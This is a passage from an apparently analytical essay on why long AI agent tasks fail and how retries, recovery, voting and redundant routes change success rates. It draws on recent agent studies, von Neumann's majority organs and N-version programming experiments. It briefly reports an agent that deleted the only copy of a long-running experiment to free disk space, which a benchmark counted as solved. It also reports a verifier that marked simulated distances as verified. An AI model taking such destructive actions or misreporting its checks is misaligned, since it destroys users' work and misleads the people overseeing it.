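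Reasoning made a far greater difference. The largest models without reasoning could add up no more than six numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 with reasoning could add up 2,176, which implies about one error in 10,000 steps under the product model.

The decline in accuracy with a correct history shortens the error-free horizon that Sinha and colleagues report. Self-conditioning cannot shorten it, because it begins only after the first mistake. Self-conditioning matters for tasks that tolerate some errors or let the agent repair them, and it can make retries much less useful. On the 500-step task with 99% accuracy per step and a perfect check, one retry per step gave 95% success. If seeing its own failure raised the agent's chance of failing the retry from 1% to 20%, success would fall to 37%.

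Retries would also no longer make S rise more steeply as q falls. If that 20% stayed fixed while q fell, the failure rate per step would be proportional to q instead of q², and q would have to fall 22-fold for S to rise from 10% to 90%, the same as without retries. When the failure rate is proportional to q², a 4.7-fold fall is enough.

### Clusters of errors in longer tasks

Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on the running-sum task is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. They also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that about 48% of the failures on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 20% on GAIA (questions for general assistants) resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it lacks the skill to do better,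 and we can't always tell from the record of a failed run which was the cause.

The same doubt applies to SWE-agent, a 2024 system in which language models repair software. Wang and colleagues cite its developers' finding that GPT-4's code edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Part of that drop would occur even if failed edits did no harm, because edits that fail once tend to be harder.

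Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, assembled 2,518 runs by many different agents, mostly on software and terminal tasks. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. The researchers conclude that errors spread. That is probably true, but differences between runs can produce a ratio this large even if errors don't spread. Suppose each step has a 60% chance of being wrong in one run out of 20 and a 2% chance in the others, whatever happened at earlier steps. Across all the runs combined, a step is then about 12 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one.

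*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) removed much of this problem by comparing runs of the same model on the same task. In Toolathlon, a benchmark of agents that use software tools, 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each. In 515 model-task pairs, some runs succeeded and others failed. Lee defined the usual path for a task as the set of tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. On a scale from 0 to 1, successful runs overlapped with this set by 0.06 more than failed runs from the same pair. After a call to a tool outside the set, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be outside it too. The base rate was 18.1%.

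Lee treats these comparisons as a natural experiment showing that leaving the usual path causes failure, and Wang and colleagues accept that the design supports causal claims. The design rules out differences in ability and difficulty as explanations, but the random sampling that makes runs differ affects everything in a run, not only the choice of tools. The gap in overlap was indistinguishable from zero during the first half of the runs and became clear only near the end. Lee interprets this pattern as gradual drift, but it could also arise if runs went wrong for some other reason and the agents then tried unusual tools to rescue them, or stopped before they had used the usual ones.

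The clustering of unusual calls also has a simple explanation, since an agent that needs an unusual tool will often call it several times in a row, for example to read a long document page by page. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved difference between runs could affect both the path and the outcome. To test this, Lee proposes copying a run at the point where it starts to drift, steering one copy back to the usual tools and leaving the other alone.

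Lee also estimates that if a monitor restarted the one-third of runs with the least overlap when they were three-quarters complete, their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not test this, and the estimate assumes that the new runs would follow the usual path as closely as successful runs do. Average success in the 515 pairs was 49%, so an ordinary restart would probably achieve only about half the estimated gain.

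### What agents do with evidence of an error

To recover from an error, agents first have to notice it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs in which several language-model agents shared a task, mostly answering questions that require research. The error behind the failure occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

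An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. Agents responded in about a third of all runs, usually with a new plan or a retry, but no response fully cleared the faulty state. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents soon got stuck in a similar loop.

These figures cannot be used to estimate r, because the sample contains only failed runs. When an agent repairs its error, the run often succeeds and so is left out of the sample. The annotation rule narrows the selection further by selecting only the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. In the three-state example with r at 25%, agents repair five out of six errors, yet every failed run ends with an error they did not repair. Some agents in the sample did repair errors. In 11 runs, Wang and colleagues placed the decisive error later than human annotators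 had, mostly because the agent had already repaired the error the annotators chose.

Claude, a language model, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not yet checked its judgments against those of people following the same instructions. They could compare only the location of the error, which Claude placed within one step of an existing human label in 59% of 88 runs. Deciding whether a passage contradicts a belief takes more interpretation than locating an error, and a reader who knows that the run failed can spot clues more easily. The 72% and 88% are therefore rough estimates.

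The annotations also suggest what recovery would require. In 35 of the 95 runs, returning the agent's own state to the point just before the error would have been enough. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so an agent that resumed from the earlier point would probably have repeated the mistake. These are judgments, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents.

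### How often agents recover

Rahman and colleagues included successful runs, so their data can show agents recovering from mistakes. Human annotators located the first mistake. Agents still solved the task after it in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected it. Even if agents detected the mistake in every run they went on to solve, at most half of the detected mistakes were followed by success.

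If agents repaired only 30.5% of their errors, recovery would move the composite curve by a factor of 1.4 on the log q axis, or about six months if error rates halved every year. The true share of errors repaired is probably higher, because a run that recovers from its first mistake can still fail because of a later one.

Feedback from the environment seems to matter as much as whether the agent notices its mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that coding agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway, because their environment gives them plenty of feedback. Agents in the terminal tasks more often noticed that something was wrong but remained stuck. This comparison is observational, and the two kinds of task differ in other ways.

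Benchmarks can also count a run as a success when the agent has done damage. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. In the three-state model this run ends contaminated, so a test that doesn't check for such damage measures something closer to survival than to clean finishes.

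In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) started from 619 failed runs by six agents that operate desktop programs, and located the error behind each failure. Most errors were wrong decisions, such as using records from the wrong year, and only 19% were faulty actions, such as a misplaced click. A misplaced click usually shows on the next screen, but a wrong decision may not. The median error took 17 steps to become apparent, and in 60% of the runs where the error became apparent, it did so only at the last step.

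The researchers then returned each agent to points in its own failed runs up to 25 steps after the error, without telling it that anything was wrong. Agents recognised a problem between 8% and 44% of the time, depending on the agent and the number of steps since the error. No agent solved more than 25.5% of the tasks within three tries. Recognising the problem made little difference, as an average of 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent recognised it and 12.2% when it did not. Agents often named the problem but left the damage in place or repaired only part of it.

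These rates do not measure how much harm an error does, because Hu and colleagues selected tasks that the agents had already failed, which were probably hard for them anyway. Measuring the harm would require comparing runs that resume after an error with fresh attempts by the same agent at the same task. The gap between 15.6% and 12.2% may also reflect a difference in difficulty between the errors that agents recognise and those they miss.

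*Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested where an agent should resume after a failure. The agent, EvoCUA-32B, got up to five more tries at desktop tasks it had failed. It started again from the beginning, from the step before the error, from a randomly chosen earlier step, or from a step that a language model picked. All three partial restarts beat a complete restart, but their advantage shrank as the agent got more tries. The researchers set the starting point themselves, so the comparison supports a causal claim. The result also agrees with the calculation that retrying one step is more efficient than repeating the whole task. However, the researchers restored the earlier state for the agent, which is rarely possible on a live website.

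Bang and colleagues also tested whether agents can recover on their own after going off course. They selected successful runs whose actions completed the task every time they were replayed, then drove the agent off course partway through. A recovery counted only if the rest of the original actions then completed the task. Agents that simply carried on rarely recovered. A separate recovery procedure that was given the earlier state as its target succeeded more than ten times as often.

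Agents therefore seem to have much of the skill needed to undo their errors but seldom use it unprompted. A general instruction to watch for mistakes would probably achieve less than the tenfold difference suggests, because the recovery procedure relied on knowing both that something was wrong and where to return. The criterion may also miss agents that repaired the damage without going back. Bang and colleagues found that poor recovery attempts could derail a run further.

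Whether recovery affects the steepness of the composite curve depends on how recovery changes as agents improve. If r stays constant while q falls, the curve for long tasks shifts along the log q axis and keeps almost the same width. If r doubled whenever q halved, and stayed well above b, each halving of q would cut the hazard to a quarter. S would then rise from 10% to 90% as q fell 4.7-fold, instead of 22-fold.

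Results from the six desktop agents do not settle which of these is more accurate. Kimi-K3 solved 67% of the simpler source tasks within three tries from a clean start but recognised at most 18.5% of its own errors, while OpenCUA-72B solved 5% and recognised up to 26%. Agents that did well from a clean start tended to recover completely more often, though Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception. But each agent faced only its own errors, and a strong agent's errors may be harder to repair.

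Training can improve recovery. Hu and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 runs that each contained an error and its repair. The trained model recognised 35.2% of errors, up from 19.9%, while a version trained on the same amount of text from successful runs recognised 23.6%. From a clean start, it solved 24.5% of the source tasks within three tries, up from 9.2%, while the other version solved 13.8%. This is good evidence that practice in recovery helps more than additional general practice, although some of the repairs came from a separate teacher model, which may explain part of the gain. The trained model still completed no tasks when it took over a run 20 or more steps after one of its original errors.

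## Voting among repeated answers

In voting, an agent answers the same question several times, and a program accepts the most common answer. The program only has to check which answers match, not which are right. Unlike retries and recovery, voting can therefore help even when nothing reveals an error.

### How a vote changes the odds

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong answers are identical, so the right answer has a single rival. The agent keeps answering until one of the two leads by k votes. A sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, with a right votes and a − k wrong ones, has probability p^a × (1 − p)^(a−k). Switching every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability p^(a−k) × (1 − p)^a. The first is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, and every winning sequence has a counterpart of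 this kind. The odds that the winner is right are therefore

(p/(1 − p))^k.

With p = 0.9, the odds that a single answer is correct are 9 to 1, and the odds that an answer leading by three votes is correct are 729 to 1. On a 100-step task, voting at every step until one answer leads by three raises S from 0.003% to 87% and takes an average of 3.7 votes per step. Taking the majority of exactly five votes at every step would use more votes and raise S to only 42%. The first-to-lead rule does better because it uses extra votes only where the answers disagree.

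With p = 0.4, the same rule makes each step less reliable. The odds fall from 2:3 to 8:27, so the right answer wins 23% of the time instead of 40%. At p = 0.5 voting changes nothing, and above 0.5 enough votes can achieve any reliability. Just above 0.5, however, each vote helps very little. At p = 0.55, an error rate of 0.1% per step requires a lead of 35, which takes about 350 votes on average.

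Retrying with a check that misses some errors adds a constant to the log odds, so it shifts the composite curve along the log-odds axis without changing its width. Voting multiplies the log odds by k, which squeezes the curve towards p = 0.5 and divides its width by k. The table shows the effect for 100 steps.

| Lead required (k) | p at S = 10% | p at S = 90% | Width in p | q at S = 50% | Fall in q from S = 10% to S = 90% | Width in log odds |
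|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (single answer) | 0.977 | 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.007 | 21.6-fold | 3.10 |
| 3 | 0.778 | 0.908 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 2.4-fold | 1.03 |
| 5 | 0.680 | 0.798 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 1.6-fold | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.07 | 0.38 | 1.2-fold | 0.31 |

The rise is also steeper on the log q axis. If failure rates halved every year, S would climb from 10% to 90% in about a year and a quarter with a lead of three, but would take almost four and a half years with single answers. The rise is wider against p itself, as it was with retries.

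Voting until one answer leads by three does almost as well as three tries with a perfect verifier, which reach S = 50% at q = 0.19 and need a 2.8-fold fall in q. But the vote takes more answers per step, 3.7 at p = 0.9 compared with 1.1 for the verifier.

The threshold is 0.5 only when there is a single possible wrong answer. The right answer has to be the most common one, which does not require a majority. If an agent is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six other answers, the right answer will still win the vote, since each wrong answer gets only 10%.

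### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The idea of correcting errors by voting goes back to the early days of computing. John von Neumann (1952) asked how a machine could work reliably if each of its parts sometimes failed, in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. The text comes from lectures he gave in January 1952 and published in 1956. His main component, the majority organ, has three inputs and outputs the signal that at least two of them carry.

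If three copies of a machine feed a majority organ, and each copy is wrong with probability η, independently, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. When η is below one half, this is smaller than η, and repeating the process drives it to zero. When η is above one half, repetition drives it to one. The organ itself also fails with some probability ε, so the new error rate is

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

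Repetition then cannot reduce the error rate below roughly ε. With ε at 8%, the error rate settles at about 10%. If ε is one sixth or more, the error rate drifts to one half whatever its starting value, and the output no longer carries information.

The physicist Murray Gell-Mann, whom von Neumann thanks in his introduction, recalls on Web of Stories that he and his colleagues hoped to build a reliable computer from units that worked only slightly more than half the time. If the voting units were equally unreliable, three-way votes could not have achieved this, because von Neumann's limit requires those units to fail less than one sixth of the time.

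When the answers are numbers or moves in a game, today's AI systems can use ordinary software to count the votes, so ε is practically zero. ε matters when another model has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. If that model picks a wrong answer at 0.1% of steps, S on a 1,000-step task can't exceed about 37%, however many votes each step gets.

Von Neumann's formula also requires the three inputs to fail independently. Without that assumption, he could guarantee only that the error rate stays below ε + 3η, a bound higher than the error rate of one machine. His first construction kept the inputs independent by copying everything, but he called it impractical because each added layer tripled the number of parts. His second carried each signal on a bundle of lines and shuffled the lines between stages, so that copies of the same signal would not meet in the same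 organ.

Moore and Shannon (1956), in *Reliable circuits using less reliable relays*, used networks of relays instead of votes. *How Reliable are Compositions of Series and Parallel Networks Compared with Hammocks?* describes their results as much more encouraging than von Neumann's. A network of four relays shows why. The relays form two pairs connected in parallel, and the relays within each pair are connected in series, so current flows through a pair only if both close. If each relay closes with probability p, the network conducts with probability 2p² − p⁴. Relays that close 90% of the time when they should make a network that conducts 96% of the time. If they close 10% of the time when they should stay open, the network conducts only 2% of the time.

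This network also has a threshold, at p = 0.618, where it is as likely to conduct as a single relay is to close. *Generalized S-Shapedness of Reliability Functions* credits Moore and Shannon with the result that if a network's reliability curve crosses that of a single component, it does so in an S shape. The network is less reliable than a single component below the crossing and more reliable above it. Voting is one case, with its threshold at one half.

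### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest demonstration with language models. It uses Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that reasoning models asked for the whole solution usually managed five or six disks but failed with more.

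Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, for each move. Each call received the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure for choosing the next move. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that did not involve the smallest disk. It then had to give both the move and the resulting position, and two answers counted as the same only if they matched exactly.

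The system accepted the first answer to lead by three votes. It discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format instead of trying to repair it. In preliminary tests, long and malformed answers had often come from confused, circular reasoning. Roughly one in ten answers longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in 1,000 shorter answers.

At one error in 1,000 steps, the product model predicts about 1,000 errors in the full task and almost no chance of success without voting. Under the voting formula, requiring a two-vote lead gives a 35% chance of success, and requiring a three-vote lead gives 99.9%. The system completed every move correctly. The first three votes decided most steps, and the number of undecided steps fell exponentially with each further round.

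The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps s. At an error rate of one in 1,000, adding one to the lead allows a task about 1,000 times longer. The total number of calls therefore grows in proportion to s × ln s. Since the votes on a step can run in parallel, elapsed time need only grow in proportion to s.

Cost rises much faster when each call has to produce many moves. If a call made 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy on each, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the system would need several of those to agree. By this calculation, dividing the task into single steps matters as much as voting. Dividing the task also let each call start with a fresh prompt, so the model had no earlier mistakes to imitate, and the error rate per step stayed stable as the number of disks increased.

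A few steps took far more votes than the rest, and one took 18. Under the voting rule, at least eight of those 18 votes must have been wrong, which would almost never happen if the error rate on that step were one in 1,000. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the wrong end of the list of disks on a peg and mistook the largest disk for the top one. The wrong votes were split between two versions of the resulting position, which made it easier for the right answer to lead. If one wrong version had been more common than the right answer at this step, the whole run would probably have failed, and requiring a larger lead would have made failure more certain.

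Tests on a sample are unlikely to find such steps in advance. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues answered 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice and found none with two wrong answers. But a sample of that size has about a 1% chance of including any particular step. In the full run, when they counted long answers and repaired malformed ones, many more steps had two wrong first votes than the one or two they expected if errors were independent. Discarding those answers removed some of the excess, so it helped mainly by making errors less correlated.

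The experiment tests whether a system can carry out a known plan. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided it into steps. Because they knew the right answer to every step, they could estimate p and choose k beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle and that many real tasks tolerate a few errors. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the system split the problems itself and voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved all its problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This suggests that a person need not always supply the plan, although multiplication is unusually easy to break into steps.

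### When the most common answer is wrong

The hardest step matters more as the number of votes increases. Take a 100-step task in which p is 0.95 at 99 steps and 0.4 at the last, and each step has only one possible wrong answer. Without voting, S is 0.25%. Requiring a lead of two votes raises S to 23% by removing most of the errors at the other steps. A lead of five lowers it to 12%, and a lead of ten to 2%, because the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote at the last step. Retries with a reliable verifier would soon get that step right, since the agent succeeds on two tries out of five on average.

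On a question with many possible answers, a large vote converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured the effect on accuracy by having up to 30 copies of the same model answer each question and choosing the most common answer (a plurality vote). On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34.3% of the time, averaged over 13 models. At least one of 30 copies was right on 54.4% of the problems. Yet going from two copies to 30 raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 percentage points.

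This is partly because the prompts asked for the answer first, so most of the models had to answer before working through a problem and mostly repeated the same guess. The two models that reasoned first regardless of the prompt gained 7.2 and 2.8 points from voting among 30 copies, while the others changed by at most one point in either direction. Two models are a small sample, but the difference makes sense because mistakes in a long calculation can vary between attempts.

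When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the sampling temperature of one model from 0.2 to 1.0, at least one of 30 copies was right more often, but the vote was no more accurate because the additional answers were spread over many wrong ones. When copies in teams of five could read each other's answers and revise their own, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. The gain was almost the same with one teammate as with 29, so it probably came mainly from the chance to reason before answering again, but the experiment did not test this by having copies revise alone.

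Fortuna and Bertalanič also derive a limit on what voting can gain. If each question has only one possible wrong answer, unlimited voting turns a success rate p_k on question k into 1 if it is above one half and 0 if it is below. The change is never larger than 2p_k(1 − p_k). Averaged over all questions, with mean success m and correlation ρ between attempts at the same question, this gives

|gain from voting| ≤ 2m(1 − m)(1 − ρ).

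For m = 34% and ρ = 0.78, the average correlation in the data, voting could change accuracy by at most ten percentage points. The actual gains averaged 11% to 21% of the limit, depending on the benchmark. ρ reflects differences in difficulty between questions, and voting can correct little when ρ is high.

As with whole-task retries, a benchmark average shows little of the steepening that voting causes on each question. Suppose the log odds of success are normally distributed across questions, with enough spread that ρ is 0.78 at the midpoint of the average curve. If a general improvement then raised all the log odds together, unlimited voting would turn the gradual rise on each question into a jump, but the average score would rise over a range only about 3% narrower than without voting.

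Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that on rough estimation problems, such as how many of something exist in the world, about 87% of a model's squared error (on a logarithmic scale) was the same in every attempt at a question. Averaging any number of attempts could therefore remove at most the remaining 13%.

### The effective number of votes

Statisticians have a standard way to express how much correlated votes are worth. If N votes all have the same variance and every pair has correlation ρ, their average varies as much as the average of

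N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ. For copies of one model with ρ = 0.78, thirty votes are worth 1.27 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than 1.28.

Voting can raise or lower accuracy at the same effective number of votes. Suppose each question in a set has only one possible wrong answer, and the success rate is 70% on half the questions and 10% on the other half. Unlimited voting raises the average from 40% to 50%. If the rates are 90% and 30% instead, it lowers the average from 60% to 50%. The correlation between repeated answers is 0.375 in both sets, so the effective number of votes is also the same.

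Using different models should make the votes more independent, but their errors can still be correlated. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, released in 2024 and 2025. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

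The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a developer would need some correct answers to pick that judge in advance. The judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those. Kohli calculates that independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong.

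Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely helped. Kohli simulated independent judges with the same patterns of error and found that their majority would be right about 94% of the time on the main dataset. Weighting closed less than 1% of the gap between 72% and 94%. Across all the datasets, the best method that did not give erratic results closed at most 11% of the gap. Changing the prompt or the temperature had almost no effect on the correlation between judges, and asking them to reason first raised the correlation to 0.46. Reasoning may make one model's attempts at a calculation more varied, but it doesn't reliably make different models disagree.

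Some of the apparent error may be legitimate disagreement with the crowd, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences that divided people. Yet on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli attributes just 7% of the gap to shared difficulty, but measures difficulty by how much people disagreed. A question can be hard for models and easy for people, so shared difficulty probably explains more than 7%.

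By the same measure, small panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This comparison favours people because the majority of human labels defines the right answer, so most people can't be wrong about the same pair. Even so, the results show that a unanimous panel of models is much weaker evidence than it looks. The reasons that models from different developers share errors also matter for alternative routes to a goal.

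One alternative to voting is to compare the reasoning behind the answers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, studied cases where voting always fails because most agents agreed on a wrong answer while a minority had the right one. Their system arranges the agents' written reasoning as a tree, finds the points where it diverges, and has another model judge which branch is better supported there. It recovered the right answer in 65% of these cases on GSM8K and 82% on a set of competition problems.

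The overall gain was smaller, about three percentage points over majority voting across four systems and four benchmarks. The majority is wrong in only some cases, and a judge can also overturn a majority that was right. When a model judged the answers without the tree, it did slightly worse than voting in three of the four systems. The tree-based judge was also specially trained on examples with known answers, so it is closer to a verifier than to a vote. It can choose a correct minority answer only if at least one agent has found the right reasoning.

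## Several routes to the same goal

An agent that cannot reach a goal by one method can sometimes reach it by another. If it fails to book a flight on the airline's website, it can use a travel site or phone the airline. Changing methods differs from retrying, because whatever blocked the first method may not block the second. Suppose the agent cannot get past a website's login page on 30% of tasks, however often it tries. Retrying on that site cannot raise the success rate above 70%. If two other methods also fail permanently on 30% of tasks each, and all the failures are independent, trying all three methods raises the limit to about 97%.

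Different methods usually share some steps. Every way of booking the flight requires the right passenger name and a valid payment card.

### Shared and separate steps

Suppose a goal has m routes of n steps each. All routes share s of these steps, the other n − s belong to one route only, and every step succeeds independently with probability p. The agent notices when a route has failed and then tries the next one. The separate part of a route succeeds with probability p^(n−s), so the separate parts all fail with probability (1 − p^(n−s))^m, and

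S = p^s × [1 − (1 − p^(n−s))^m].

If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.95, a single 20-step route succeeds 36% of the time. With three separate routes, at least one succeeds 74% of the time, but this falls to 56% if the routes share ten steps. Adding more routes cannot raise this chance above 60%, the probability of getting the ten shared steps right.

| Routes of 20 steps | S at p = 0.95 | Width in p | q at S = 50% | Fall in q from S = 10% to S = 90% |
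|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36% | 0.10 | 0.034 | 20.7-fold |
| Three, no shared steps | 74% | 0.12 | 0.076 | 5.0-fold |
| Ten, no shared steps | 99% | 0.13 | 0.126 | 2.7-fold |
| Three, ten shared steps | 56% | 0.14 | 0.058 | 14.2-fold |
| Unlimited, ten shared steps | 60% | 0.20 | 0.067 | 19.6-fold |

Separate routes move the rise to higher failure rates and make it steeper on the log q axis, just as whole-task retries do, because with s = 0 the formula is the same as for m whole attempts with a perfect check. If failure rates halved every year, S would climb from 10% to 90% in about two years and four months with three separate routes, compared with almost four and a half years with one. If the three routes share ten steps, the climb takes three years and ten months. As more routes are added, the curve approaches that of the ten shared steps alone, and the extra steepness disappears.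 Plotted against p itself, the rise is wider with several routes than with one in all the table's examples.

To improve such a system, a developer should usually start with the shared steps. In the example with three routes and ten shared steps, halving the failure rate of the separate steps raises S from 56% to 59%, while halving that of the shared steps raises it to 73%.

### Faults that defeat every route

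A common-cause failure has the same effect as a failed shared step, but the shared weakness may not appear in the plan. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

Reliability engineers often describe such faults with the beta-factor model, which assumes that a fixed fraction of each part's failures comes from a cause that disables all the parts. Call this fraction c, and let each route fail with probability Q. For small Q, the chance that all m routes fail is then roughly

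cQ + ((1 − c)Q)^m.

If each route fails 10% of the time and a shared cause accounts for 10% of those failures (c = 10%), three routes all fail about 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. Adding more routes cannot reduce this below 1%. Halving each route's failure rate cuts the joint failure rate only about twofold, compared with eightfold for three independent routes. The only ways to do much better are to find and remove the shared cause or to add a route that it does not affect.

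Positive association between steps raises S above the product model's figure when a task needs every step, but positive association between routes lowers S when a task needs only one route. This is because the inequality that Esary and colleagues proved for successes also applies to failures, so the chance that all routes fail is at least the product of their separate chances of failing. In the three-route example without shared steps, S would lie between 36% and 74%.

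Both effects can occur in one task. In the earlier Beta example, step accuracy averages 90% but varies with how well the agent understands the task, and a 20-step route succeeds 31% of the time, compared with 12% if the steps were independent. If the agent tries three routes with the same understanding of the task, at least one succeeds 51% of the time. The figure would be 67% if the agent formed a fresh understanding for each route, and 32% if all the steps were independent. In this case, correlation helps within the routes more than it hurts between them.

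### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The best-known test of independence between routes comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several programmers separately write programs for the same task, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority output. Advocates hoped that separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input. By the mid-1980s, engineers had applied the idea in the Airbus A310, which used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and in railway signals around Gothenburg, which turned red if two programs disagreed.

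Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program had to read simulated radar data, test 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all versions on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

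Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates implied only about 126 such cases if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

The errors often came from the same gaps in knowledge. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programmers from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them.

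Redundancy still removed most failures. Knight and Leveson later put the average failure rate at about 700 per million inputs for one version and 40 per million for a majority vote of three. Given the versions' individual failure rates, the vote would have failed only about once per million inputs if the versions had failed independently. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the voting system's failure rate about fortyfold.

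Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment was small, that it used "classroom programmers", and that stricter development and testing would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had counted identical faults in the critics' own programs but never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so a count of identical faults can't establish independence. Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA experiment in which one of the critics had taken part. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the critics', and it again rejected independence.

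Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument about independence, though they tested only one small problem and said that the result might not extend to others. Mark Joseph, one of their critics, raised another objection that has more force for AI agents. He argued that a majority of versions can produce a wrong output only if they make similar errors. If they fail in different ways, their disagreement exposes the problem. Knight and Leveson replied that giving no output is also a failure, which is true of an interceptor. But an agent that can tell it has no reliable answer may still be able to try another route.

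Testing can disprove independence, but it can hardly establish independence where engineers need it most. If two programs must fail together less than once in a billion runs, confirming this takes billions of runs. Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that neither experiments nor subjective arguments justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

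### Why separate developers fail on the same inputs

Programmers need not communicate, or even share a misconception, for their programs to fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave an explanation that depends only on some inputs being harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so, as with an agent's repeated attempts at tasks of varying difficulty, the chance that both fail on a random input is

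E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is how often two programs would fail together if their failures were independent, and the second is positive unless every input is equally hard. If 1% of inputs each cause a tenth of programs to fail and the rest cause no failures, a program fails on 0.1% of inputs on average. Two programs fail together on 0.01% of inputs, which is 100 times the rate expected under independence.

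Eckhardt and Lee call θ the intensity of coincident errors. Redundancy works better against hardware wear than against design faults. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that physical wear tends to make parts fail independently, while design faults may not. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses how testing and debugging make each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse.

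The formula assumes that all the programs come from the same population of programmers and methods. If two methods find different inputs hard, each needs its own function, θ_A or θ_B, and the chance that both fail is

E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be negative, in which case two routes do better than independent ones would. Suppose method A fails 10% of the time on half of all tasks and 50% of the time on the other half, and method B does the reverse. Each fails 30% of the time overall. Two attempts with method A both fail 13% of the time, but one attempt with each method fails only 5% of the time, compared with 9% if the methods were independent. The value of a second method therefore depends on whether its hard cases differ from those of the first, and a different name or a different user does not guarantee that they do.

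### Twenty-seven programmers replaced by coding agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. It used combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 attempts at the same specification, of which 48 passed the acceptance test. When tested on a million inputs, 27 of these programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

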